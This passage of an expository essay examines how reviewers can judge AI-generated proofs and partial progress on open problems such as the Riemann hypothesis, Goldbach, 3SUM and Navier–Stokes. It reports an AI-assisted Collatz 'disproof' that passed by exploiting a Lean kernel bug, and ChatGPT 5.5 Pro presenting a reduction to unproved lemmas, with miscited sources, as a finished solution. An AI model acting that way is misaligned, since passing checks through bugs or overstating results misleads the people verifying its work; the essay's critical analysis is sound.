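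The fourth question matters because kernels have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about number sequences generated by a simple rule. The proof contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a bug in the kernel. It also passed an out-of-date version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Separate checkers therefore help only if they are up to date and don't share the same bug.

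Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks on the Riemann proof and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted. It proves the same theorems in less than half a percent of the original length, so the length of an AI-written proof is evidently a very poor measure of how much mathematics the proof needs.

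The certificate leaves no reasonable doubt about the theorem, but it doesn't show which ideas are new, why they work or where else they might help. Rubinstein is writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of November 22 still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove, so its result was only conditional, although Lean had already checked a full proof.

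Other mathematicians are doing similar work on an earlier AI proof. In October, OpenAI proved that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist, which ruled out an especially troublesome way for the generalized Riemann hypothesis to fail. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians have since competed to find the simplest proof, and that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, has a three-page version. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly, but asks an AI system for the main ideas and then tries to fill in the details.

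### Between prose and Lean

Many attempts will never reach Lean, because the libraries lack the definitions or nobody wants to pay for the translation. Barkallah and colleagues propose a format called pseudo-formal proof as a compromise. It keeps the ordinary language but divides the argument into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. Like a blueprint, it also records which modules use which others. The checking has four steps:

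1. A language model rewrites the proof in this format. It can also compare the result with the original and fix discrepancies.
2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the conclusions it borrows from other modules are correct.
3. Another call to the model combines the error reports into a verdict, using whatever level of strictness the user wants.
4. The system can repeat the process several times and accept the proof only if every run accepts it.

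The format helps when a proof uses an earlier result in a stronger form than was proved. In one olympiad solution, a proposition showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. The checker spotted the difference because the lemma's module contained the proposition exactly as proved.

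Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 AI proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had found 24 errors. They measured precision, the share of the checker's complaints that matched a real error, and recall, the share of real errors that it found:

| One run of GPT-5.5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the proof as written | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Checking the pseudo-formal version | 0.77 | 0.66 |

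The pseudo-formal version caught about 16 of the 24 errors instead of 13, with about the same rate of false alarms. Three extra errors are too few to estimate the benefit reliably. The test also left out less clear-cut cases, because the team kept only proofs whose referees all called for major revisions or all found them essentially flawless. A larger test used 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. The method again did better than checking the papers directly, but even after eight runs it missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors.

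The separate report on each module is the most useful output for judging partial progress. It lets a reviewer see which lemmas still hold when the main argument fails, and which later conclusions depend on the broken step. But these reports are an AI grader's opinions and lack the guarantee that Lean provides. A proof in which nine of ten modules pass may also be no better than the Goldbach blueprint, so the reviewer still has to read the tenth module.

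## Special cases, weaker bounds and parameters

A reviewer who knows exactly what an attempt proves still has to decide how close the result comes to solving the whole problem. One way is to rank results by a parameter, such as the number of primes needed in the sum for Goldbach's conjecture.

Anyone can invent a numerical scale for partial progress on an open problem, and improvement on it may mean very little. Before giving credit for a better number, a reviewer should ask whether the final value would settle the problem, whether the method can reach that value, and whether a known barrier stops it earlier.

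### Three scales for the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number as input, and it equals zero at infinitely many inputs. The zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis puts all of them on the vertical line where the real part is ½. By September 2026, mathematicians could measure progress towards it in at least three ways:

| Quantity | Best proved value | Value the hypothesis requires | Would that value prove the hypothesis? |
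|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros on the line | At least 67.2% | 100% | No |
| De Bruijn–Newman constant Λ | At most 0.1787854 | At most 0 | Yes |
| Upper limit on the real part of a zero | 1 | ½ | Yes |

Anthropic reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude raised the proved share of zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. This share is the limit of the proportion of zeros up to a given height, as that height grows without bound. Even a share of 100 percent would therefore allow infinitely many exceptions, just as non-squares make up 100 percent of whole numbers in this sense, although there are infinitely many squares.

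Anthropic's team asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself, but according to Scientific American, Claude soon gave up and turned to the question about shares. Anthropic later sorted the runs and found that two had supplied the core ideas for the new record. Another 30, aimed at the hypothesis, had ended up refuted, closed or unused, including one that had only reduced the hypothesis to a stronger statement.

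The constant Λ is a better scale, but the method used to bound it could have kept lowering the upper bound for decades without ever proving the hypothesis. Gomila combined an existing computer check of the hypothesis up to a certain height with about 3.1 million further machine-checked certificates. Lowering the bound further requires checks to greater heights, and no finite check of this kind brings it to 0.

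### The parity barrier

Sometimes mathematicians can prove in advance that a method has a limit. The best-known example in number theory concerns sieves, which estimate how many primes a set contains by counting multiples. To count the primes up to 100, for instance, one can subtract the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7, then correct for numbers subtracted more than once. Larger problems need so many corrections that their small errors can add up to more than the answer, so sieve theorists use only some of the corrections and get upper and lower bounds instead. A sieve's only input is roughly how many members of the set are divisible by d, for each d that isn't too large.

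In the 1940s, Atle Selberg found that this information can't reveal primes. The argument is short:

1. Sort the whole numbers by whether they have an even or an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The number 10 = 2 × 5 goes in the even class, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 in the odd class. Every prime is in the odd class, because it has one prime factor.
2. Count multiples in each class. The two classes are almost the same size, and the multiples of any small number also split almost equally between them.
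3. Suppose a sieve used such counts to prove that the odd class contains at least M primes. The even class has nearly the same counts, so the same reasoning would give it about M primes too. It has none, so M can't be meaningfully above zero.

The numbers up to a million show how little a sieve has to go on:

| | Even class | Odd class |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers | 499,735 | 500,265 |
| Multiples of 10 | 49,856 | 50,144 |
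| Multiples of 100 | 4,953 | 5,047 |
| Primes | 0 | 78,498 |

This matters for Goldbach's conjecture, which can be approached by proving that every large even number N is the sum of a prime and a number with at most k prime factors. Alfréd Rényi showed in the 1940s that some fixed k works, others had reached k = 3 by 1965, and in 1973 Chen Jingrun published a proof of k = 2 for every sufficiently large N. The conjecture needs k = 1, but the parity barrier lies between 2 and 1, and k = 1 remains unproved more than fifty years after Chen's proof.

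A barrier applies to a method and the information it uses, so another method, or the same method with more information, may still solve the problem. In 1998, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec proved that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴. They used a sieve with extra information that distinguishes numbers with an even number of prime factors from those with an odd number. Reviewers can quickly check any AI proof of Goldbach's conjecture that uses a sieve by looking for such information. If there isn't any, the proof is wrong, even if they haven't found the mistake.

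### When the smallest improvement is enough

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n integers add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps, and a cleverer method takes about n². The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount, however small. A similar hypothesis was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network required an exponent of 3.

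*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both the 3SUM and APSP conjectures with a proof that began as the output of an internal Anthropic model. It lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Both improvements come from a faster way to compute selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices.

This improvement has almost no practical value. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm halves the work only when n<sup>0.0008</sup> reaches 2, which requires a list of about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers.

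The previous record for shortest paths looks better at any realistic size. *Beat n^3 / 2^{Omega(sqrt(log n))} for All-Pairs Shortest Paths*, a page on an individual's list of open problems, credits it to Ryan Williams in 2014. His algorithm's running time is n³ divided by a factor that grows roughly like 2<sup>√(log n)</sup>. If the constants are 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, that factor is about 22 for a million points, whereas an exponent of 2.9995 saves 0.7 percent. Under the same assumptions, the new algorithm would be faster only beyond 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> points. But Williams's factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, so his result left the exponent at 3 and did not refute the hypothesis.

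The hypothesis mattered for a whole family of problems. Vassilevska Williams and Williams had shown in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that either all of them have algorithms with an exponent below 3 or none do. The new result therefore speeds up the entire family. Conditional results of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem can't have a faster algorithm" are still correct, but they are no longer evidence that the problem is hard.

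The evidence for the two hypotheses had been fairly thin. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes notes from two years earlier, in which the main reason for believing them was that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success. The notes already included the caveat that this wasn't mathematical evidence.

Only the first improvement on this scale's starting value had special significance, because it refuted the hypothesis. If another system lowered the bound from 1.9992 to 1.998, the reduction would be larger than the first, but it would only give a better bound.

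A third hypothesis, refuted the same month, had its important value at the other end of the scale. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can meet a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and better algorithms had lowered the 2 to about 1.31. These improvements were consistent with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which the number can't be brought arbitrarily close to 1. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm, again found by an internal Claude model, that takes fewer than cⁿ steps for large enough n, for every c above 1. This doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because a running time such as 2<sup>√n</sup> is enough to refute the hypothesis, but a problem is in P only if its running time can be bounded by a fixed power of n.

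### Records with no finish line

Some scales have no final value. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is (3, 5), and a geometric construction turns it into (129/100, 383/1000) and then into infinitely many other solutions in fractions. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to produce all the others this way, apart from a finite set. This curve has rank 1. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

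Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A curve of rank 32 rules out a maximum of 31, but it is equally compatible with a maximum of 32, a maximum of 1,000 or no maximum. Proving that ranks are unbounded would require a construction that works for every rank, and proving that they are bounded would require an argument about all curves.

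The new curves aren't even strong evidence against existing predictions of a limit. In *A heuristic for boundedness of ranks of elliptic curves*, Park, Poonen and colleagues (2019) suggested that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21, and the record curves could all be among those exceptions. We would learn more about the open question from a new way to build high-rank curves than from raising the record by three, even if the new method's first curve only had rank 25.

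### The 7/8 strip and the full proof

The most informative case of 2026 is the limit on the real part of a zero of the Riemann zeta function. The full Riemann hypothesis followed within weeks, so people's judgments of the partial result could be checked unusually quickly.

Before October, mathematicians could only exclude zeros from a region that narrows with height. Bellotti, Trudgian and Yang (2026), in *Zero-free regions inspired by work of Heath-Brown*, proved that a zero at height t ≥ 3 must have a real part below 1 − 1/(4.896 log t). At a height of 10<sup>12</sup>, the real part must therefore be at least about 0.007 below 1. This margin shrinks towards zero as the height increases, so the best upper bound on the real part that held at every height was still 1.

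On October 6, OpenAI released a 199-page AI proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians call any such fixed limit below 1 a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the number of primes below x is now known to differ from its predicted value by at most roughly x<sup>7/8</sup>. The full Riemann hypothesis would give roughly x<sup>1/2</sup>. For x = 10<sup>40</sup>, those bounds are about 10<sup>35</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup>. The result moved the limit on the real part from 1 to 7/8, a quarter of the way to the ½ in the full hypothesis.

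Number theorists thought it was worth far more than a quarter. Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called it by far the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics yet.

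Leech and colleagues quote Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, as saying that nobody had imagined proving the 7/8 result without also proving the full hypothesis. On that view, a proof of 7/8 would suggest that the rest is close, but this proof contained no new concept of the kind people had been waiting for. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech described it to Quanta Magazine as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas.

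The full proof arrived on November 20, and nothing in the published outlines suggests that it used the strip. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* breaks it into three stages:

1. Tools from algebra and geometry supply the estimate about primes: for any small ε, certain sums over primes stay below x<sup>½ + 9ε</sup> throughout arbitrarily late ranges of x.
2. A zero with real part above ½ would force these sums to grow too large. If there were a zero at 0.6, for example, one could choose ε small enough to keep the bound at x<sup>0.55</sup>, which contradicts it.
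3. Symmetry then rules out zeros to the left of ½ as well.

The argument doesn't start with 7/8 and work down. Rubinstein likewise deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates for Dirichlet characters (repeating patterns used to study primes), without listing the strip as an ingredient. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) gave his very early impression that the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to symmetry, which would make it far more than a synthesis of well-known ideas.

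By Alpöge's account, the useful result in OpenAI's release was a weaker one, the separate argument that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. Alpöge recognised it as a limited form of a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. The strip theorem already implies that these zeros don't exist, so anyone ranking the two results by strength would have put the Siegel argument second and perhaps ignored it.

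Stepanov's method counts solutions by building an auxiliary function that is zero at each one. The function's complexity limits how many zeros it can have, and a repeated zero counts more than once toward that limit. If every solution is a zero repeated many times, there must be few solutions. The Siegel argument had no such repetition, which is hard to achieve with whole numbers. The full proof finds a substitute for it.

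In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed on October 20 that people use the Siegel argument to explore the old question of whether a tenth number system of a certain kind exists (the known answer is no). For this purpose, an argument that people can quickly understand and adapt has an advantage over a stronger theorem with a 199-page proof.

This is only one case, and the strip may have helped indirectly, if only by making the hypothesis seem worth attempting. Experts are still digesting the full proof, and someone may yet find a closer connection. Calegari wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on the blog Persiflage, "Now the work on RH can begin". On present evidence, the experts were right about the strip's consequences, but its position on the scale did not help predict when or how the full proof would come.

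Mathematicians still use this scale, now for the zeta functions of number fields. Number fields are number systems made by adding numbers such as √2 to the fractions. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, proved with the AI system AxiomProver that these zeta functions have no zeros within 1/6000 of the line where the real part is 1. The full hypothesis requires a distance of 0.5. Cook (2026) reports in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* that a revised version of Thorner's paper increased the distance to 1/32, and that another paper claims about 0.12511 for a broader class of functions.

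These numbers rose very fast in October, but the latest, 0.12511, is almost exactly the 1/8 that OpenAI had reached for the ordinary zeta function. That may be a coincidence, or this family of methods may stop working near 1/8. In the second case, moving from 0.12511 to 0.126 might be harder, and more informative, than the whole rise from 1/6000 to 1/8.

### Problems that come in parts

Progress on some problems means solving separate parts rather than improving a numerical bound. The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problem on quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, has two parts. A solver must construct the theory rigorously in four dimensions, then prove that it has a mass gap, meaning that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed positive energy.

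In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of the first part. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

A proof of existence alone completes one of the two parts of the Yang–Mills Millennium Prize problem, but nobody knows whether that is half the work. Any full solution needs such a proof, because a mass gap is a property of the theory, which has to be constructed first. But the gap concerns how the theory behaves over long distances, and the methods that prove existence may give little control over that. A reviewer can therefore say with confidence that the first part is necessary, but can say much less about how near the second part is.

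For the Navier–Stokes equations, whether a result is partial depends on the official wording of the problem. The equations describe the flow of a fluid with viscosity, or internal friction, and the question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up" by developing infinite speeds. A proof of either answer solves the Clay problem. A proof that flows stay smooth may assume that no outside force acts on the fluid, while a proof of blowup may add a smooth force. These allowances make each task easier, but they also mean that both answers could be true, since forced fluids could blow up even if unforced ones always stayed smooth.

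OpenAI's September proof of blowup used an outside force. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, notes that this is one of the routes the Clay wording permits, but that it leaves open the better-known question about unforced fluids. The result was therefore a full solution to the official problem but a special case of what many people wanted to know. A reviewer has to choose which statement to judge the result against before labeling it, and should probably report both labels.

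In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University answered the better-known question by showing, with heavy help from AI, that unforced fluids can blow up too. This result is strictly stronger, because the official wording allows a force and that force can be zero. Tao says experts had expected this strategy. It first uses a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby.

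The September proof also shows how a partial result can guide where effort goes before anyone knows whether the full problem will be solved. Awan recounts that OpenAI had agents working on several Millennium problems at once, and that nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on a problem about Euler's equations, which are simpler than Navier–Stokes because they describe a fluid without viscosity. The company found their result promising and moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, where the effort grew to about 10,000 agents. They reached a solution 88 hours after the experiment began. To move the agents, OpenAI only had to judge that Navier–Stokes was now a better choice than the other problems, which is much easier than judging how much of Navier–Stokes the Euler result had solved.

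## Reformulations and reductions

Some attempts replace a problem with one presented as easier to solve, without settling any part of the original or improving a numerical result. A good replacement can be worth more than decades of work on special cases, but sometimes the new problem is only the old one in new notation.

Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Which directions does the attempt prove? If a solution to the new problem solves the old one, the attempt is a reduction. If the proof runs only the other way, solving the new problem may be no help, although refuting it would refute the original.
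2. Does the new form let people use a tool or a known theorem that they couldn't use before?
3. Has it already produced a new case, a better bound or a prediction that someone can check?
4. Is the new problem easier, or has the difficulty just moved?
5. Is the argument circular? ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Guth's problem was, because the theorem it quoted was essentially the problem itself.

A change of notation does perfectly on the first question, since anyone can translate back, but it gives nobody anything new to work with.

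### Fermat's last theorem

The classic success is Fermat's last theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In the 1980s, mathematicians reduced it to the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Roughly, this means that if one counts the curve's solutions modulo each prime, the counts match the coefficients of a modular form, a function with an extraordinary amount of symmetry. The reduction has three steps:

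1. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p ≥ 5. (Earlier proofs had dealt with the exponents 3 and 4.) Gerhard Frey used such a solution to write down the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
2. Ken Ribet proved in 1986, building on work by Jean-Pierre Serre, that if this curve is modular, then a modular form of one particular, very simple type must exist.
3. No form of that type exists, so Frey's curve can't be modular. If every elliptic curve is modular, there is no such curve and no solution to Fermat's equation.

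A reviewer in 1986 could have answered most of the five questions easily. Ribet had proved that modularity implies Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody needed the converse. The reformulation brought in the theory of modular forms, in which a short calculation can show that a form doesn't exist. It also gave people a much better reason to believe Fermat's claim, because modularity had held for every curve tested and a counterexample to Fermat would now have disproved modularity.

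Judging Ribet's reduction by the difficulty of its target would have been a mistake. Modularity covers infinitely many curves that have nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem, and most experts thought a proof was out of reach, so a reviewer could reasonably have written that Ribet had reduced a hard problem to a harder one. Andrew Wiles started working on modularity when he heard about Ribet's result. In 1995 he published a proof, with one step done jointly with Richard Taylor, for a large class of curves. This was enough because the class includes Frey's curve. A harder-looking target shouldn't count against a reduction if the target comes with better tools, particularly when proving part of it is enough.

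### Equivalents of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have proved dozens of statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and most of them never brought a proof nearer. One of the best known is Guy Robin's, from 1984. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, so that σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when

σ(n) < e<sup>γ</sup> n log log n

for every n above 5040, where e<sup>γ</sup> is a constant of about 1.781. At 5040 itself the inequality just fails, with 19,344 on the left and about 19,237 on the right.

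Robin's inequality does well on several of the questions. The implication runs both ways, a computer can check any particular n, and the reformulation has led to proofs of new cases. In 2007, YoungJu Choie and colleagues proved the inequality for every n above 5040 that isn't divisible by the fifth power of a prime, which covers 96.4 percent of all whole numbers. But the numbers that come closest to violating the inequality are divisible by high powers of small primes, so all the difficulty is in the other 3.6 percent. Proving the inequality for those numbers requires knowing how evenly the primes are spread, which was the original question.

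George Pólya published another equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis in 1927. It states that every polynomial in a certain infinite family has only real roots. Plus' *A cute problem goes big* (2019) reports that Ken Ono and colleagues revived this abandoned approach and proved a large part of a criterion that implies the hypothesis. They proved the claim for all but finitely many of the polynomials of each degree. David Farmer argued in 2020 that this is much weaker evidence than it sounds and that these polynomials are not a useful route to the hypothesis. As with Robin's inequality, the cases people can prove may not be the ones that would fail if the hypothesis were false.

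A restatement can be useful without being new. Guth and James Maynard wanted to show that exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis, if any exist, must be rare. As Quanta Magazine explains, a zero in the wrong place forces a related function, a Dirichlet polynomial, to take a very large value. They could therefore show that the exceptions are rare by proving that such a polynomial can't be large too often. Number theorists had used this translation for decades, but it let Guth apply his experience with sums of waves, and in 2024 the pair improved a bound that had stood since 1940.

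The 2026 proof uses one of the equivalents, the estimate about sums over primes. Robin's inequality doesn't appear in the route that published outlines describe. An old idea of Edmund Landau's is that an upper bound on such a sum at every large x can be enough to control the zeros. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a version in which the bound has to hold only on certain windows running from some Y to Y<sup>3/2</sup> (from 10,000 to a million, say), as long as there are such windows arbitrarily far out. The bound can also apply to a combination of several prime sums with positive weights, which gives the prover some freedom in choosing what to bound.

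Like Robin's inequality, this reformulation is logically equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, but it leaves much less to prove, and a construction from the theory of modular forms and related objects could supply what remains. When an attempt includes an equivalent statement, a reviewer can ask whether that statement is easier to verify than it looks.

People are still reformulating the argument. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) derives the hypothesis from an average of a prime sum over the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on), and again needs a bound on one side only. Despite its title, the paper is a reduction, because it does not prove the remaining arithmetic bound. Since the theorem had been verified in Lean by December, reviewers could ask whether Holtz's version makes the proof easier to follow, instead of whether anyone could ever prove that bound, as they would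 have asked in October.

### First Proof's Problem 3

Problem 3 in First Proof's second batch is a reduction small enough to follow in full. Someone splits a prize of 1 into parts of any sizes, and a player wins each part independently with probability p, so the player wins p on average. The task is to find the values of p for which the player wins at least p with probability at least p, however the prize is split.

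If there is just one part, the chance is exactly p, so no stronger guarantee is possible. The guarantee fails for every p strictly between 1/3 and 1, except 1/2. With p = 0.4 and three equal parts, the player needs at least two of them, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. The same split is a counterexample for every p between 1/3 and 1/2. Above 1/2, two equal parts give one, because the player needs both and p² is less than p unless p = 1. At exactly 1/2 the guarantee holds, because winning and losing are symmetric.

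Milojević and Sudakov (2026), in *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean*, conjecture that it also holds for every p up to 1/3. They contributed the problem to First Proof and linked it to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi (MMS) conjecture from the 1980s. The MMS conjecture is that if n numbers have a nonnegative sum and n is at least 4k, then at least a fraction k/n of the groups of k numbers also have a nonnegative sum. For example, with one 7 and seven copies of −1, exactly 7 of the 28 pairs have a nonnegative sum, namely those containing the number 7, and 7/28 equals k/n = 2/8.

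The reduction works like this:

1. Write p as a fraction k/n. Give each part of the prize to one of n people, chosen at random.
2. Pick a random group of k people. Each part belongs to someone in the group with probability k/n = p, independently of the other parts. The group's total therefore has exactly the same distribution as the player's winnings.
3. Subtract 1/n from each person's total. The n results add up to 0, so by the MMS conjecture at least a share k/n of the groups have a nonnegative sum.
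4. Such a group had at least k/n = p before the subtraction. The player therefore wins at least p with probability at least p.

A limiting argument extends this to values of p that aren't fractions. Nobody has proved the full MMS conjecture, but Alexey Pokrovskiy proved it for n ≥ 10<sup>46</sup>k, which gives the guarantee for every p up to 10<sup>−46</sup>.

*Nonnegative k-sums, fractional covers, and probability of small deviations* (Alon, Huang and Sudakov, 2011) had already proved the MMS conjecture for n ≥ 33k². With k = 10, this theorem requires only 3,300 numbers, compared with 10<sup>47</sup> for Pokrovskiy's, but it is less useful here. Approximating an arbitrary p by fractions k/n means letting k grow while n/k stays nearly fixed, so n eventually falls below 33k². The 2011 theorem therefore gives only scattered fractions, such as 2/133, and no interval.

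### How much progress is 10<sup>−46</sup>?

The known and conjectured results cover these values of p:

| Source of the result | Values of p |
|---|---|
| Coupling argument by Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz | 1/n for every whole number n |
| ProofCouncil's answer | 2/k for every whole number k from 6 upward |
| MMS link and Pokrovskiy's theorem | Everything up to 10<sup>−46</sup> |
| MMS link, if someone proves the full MMS conjecture | Everything up to 1/4 |
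| MMS link, if someone proves a restricted version down to n = 3k | Everything up to 1/3 |

Milojević and Sudakov settled about 3 parts in 10<sup>46</sup> of the suspected range, measured by length, so the result is almost no progress when judged by that parameter.

That seems like the wrong way to score it. The factor of 10<sup>46</sup> comes from Pokrovskiy's theorem, and the new idea is the link. If someone proves the MMS conjecture for n ≥ 100k, the guarantee will hold up to p = 0.01 with no further work on the probability problem. People can also use the link to test the MMS conjecture, since a way of splitting the prize that breaks the guarantee at some p up to 1/4 would disprove it.

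None of this is progress towards proving MMS. Milojević and Sudakov suspect that settling the full range up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving MMS, but they don't prove that the probability inequality implies it. Even a full proof of MMS would leave the values between 1/4 and 1/3 undecided. Milojević and Sudakov can't assume MMS down to n = 3k, because it's false when n/k is between 3 and about 3.148. A counterexample has three copies of −1 and many equal positive numbers. The probability problem produces the opposite pattern, with a few positive numbers and many equal negative ones, so they conjecture that MMS still holds for lists of that kind. The reduction moves most of the difficulty to MMS, a famous problem that has remained open despite serious attempts for almost 40 years.

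It would be fair to call this a real advance in understanding the inequality, though very little of its range is settled. In the statement they filed before the test, Milojević and Sudakov described the observation as closer to a nice note than a breakthrough.

An AI system can miss known results by failing to recognise a restatement, as ProofCouncil's answer shows. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, its main tool was a colouring criterion that becomes an instance of MMS after a trivial change of scale. The contributors knew of this link and could look up what others had proved. ProofCouncil never made the connection, so it didn't find Pokrovskiy's theorem and missed the interval up to 10<sup>−46</sup>. It still used the criterion to prove the family 2/k, which appears to be new. One member of the family, 2/7, is above 1/4, so even the full MMS conjecture wouldn't have supplied it through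 the link.

Among the other AI systems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reduced the whole range up to 1/3 to two lemmas, citing sources that don't contain them. The referees noted that a slightly weaker form of one lemma would give a version of an open conjecture by Csóka, whose *Limit theory of discrete mathematics problems* (2015) studies MMS in the limit of large n. They thought the conjecture was probably at least as hard as MMS. The step from the lemmas to the answer seemed correct, so this was a valid reduction to something nobody can prove, but it was presented as a finished solution. The UCLA harness relied on a similar comparison lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. The Princeton harness proved the known case p = 1/n and conjectured that only 1/n and 0 work, which the interval up to 10<sup>−46</sup> refutes.

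### Relatives that help and relatives that don't

Two problems can share a formula without either helping with the other. Milojević and Sudakov point out that the quantity in Problem 3 also appears in a 1960s conjecture by Stephen Samuels, though they saw no immediate route from one to the other. In August, Ling (2026) proved the conjecture in *On Samuels' Conjecture* after using GPT-5.6 Sol for mathematical discussions. The theorem gives the wrong kind of bound for Problem 3, though an AI system could easily cite it as a breakthrough on that problem. It gives an upper bound on the chance that a sum of independent amounts reaches a target, and Problem 3 needs a lower bound. In addition, the target in Problem 3 equals the average, and Samuels' bound rises to 100 percent as the target approaches the average, so it provides no information there.

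Ling's theorem did settle a different problem. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2006 that the total of independent nonnegative amounts, each averaging 1, stays less than 1 above its average with probability at least 1/e, about 37 percent. He proposed a similar formula for margins other than 1. *On some conjectures of Samuels and Feige* (Paulin, 2017) proved that Samuels' conjecture implies Feige's. This reduction looked unpromising in the way modularity had, since Samuels' conjecture is more general. In July 2026, *On Feige's conjecture* gave a short direct proof for a margin of 1, which made the reduction unnecessary for the best-known case. The version with an arbitrary margin was still open, and Ling settled it by proving Samuels' conjecture.

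Both directions of the reduction mattered for *A Proof of the Erdős Matching Conjecture for Large Matchings* (October 2026). The original question is roughly how many k-member committees a club can form without having a given number of committees that share no members. Łuczak, Mieczkowska and Šileikis turned a version for very large clubs into a probability question: if k independent copies of a nonnegative random amount have a given average, what is the greatest possible chance that they add up to at least 1? They conjectured the answer and proved the conjecture equivalent to a form of the committee problem in which committees can count fractionally. This let them settle k = 3 and some cases for every larger k. The 2026 paper proves the probability conjecture for every k. Because the equivalence was already known, a reviewer could tell from the start that such a proof would leave no cases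 of that committee problem open, unlike in Problem 3, where the values between 1/4 and 1/3 remain open.

### Progress without a proof

Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) advises people who are stuck on a problem to look for an auxiliary problem that may help them solve it. Pólya distinguished equivalent problems from one-way reductions, and also described the "inventor's paradox", that a more ambitious problem can be easier to solve. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem through modularity is an example. But Pólya was advising solvers, who can drop an auxiliary problem that doesn't help. He gave reviewers no way to tell beforehand which ambitious problem will be easier. An AI system can also generate auxiliary problems far faster than anyone can try them.

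Imre Lakatos came closer to a test in his work on scientific research programmes from around 1970. He called a change of problem progressive if it predicts new facts and some of them turn out to be true, and degenerating if it only protects a theory from refutation. In mathematics, a natural equivalent of a new fact is a new case, bound or checkable prediction. The third of the five questions is based on this idea, and Problem 3 passes because of its tiny interval and its test of MMS. Paul Feyerabend pressed the usual objection, that a programme can look degenerate for years and then recover, so researchers can't use the label to decide when to stop. Pólya's polynomials had gone unused for decades before Ono and colleagues produced new theorems from them, and it still isn't clear whether those theorems bear on the hypothesis.

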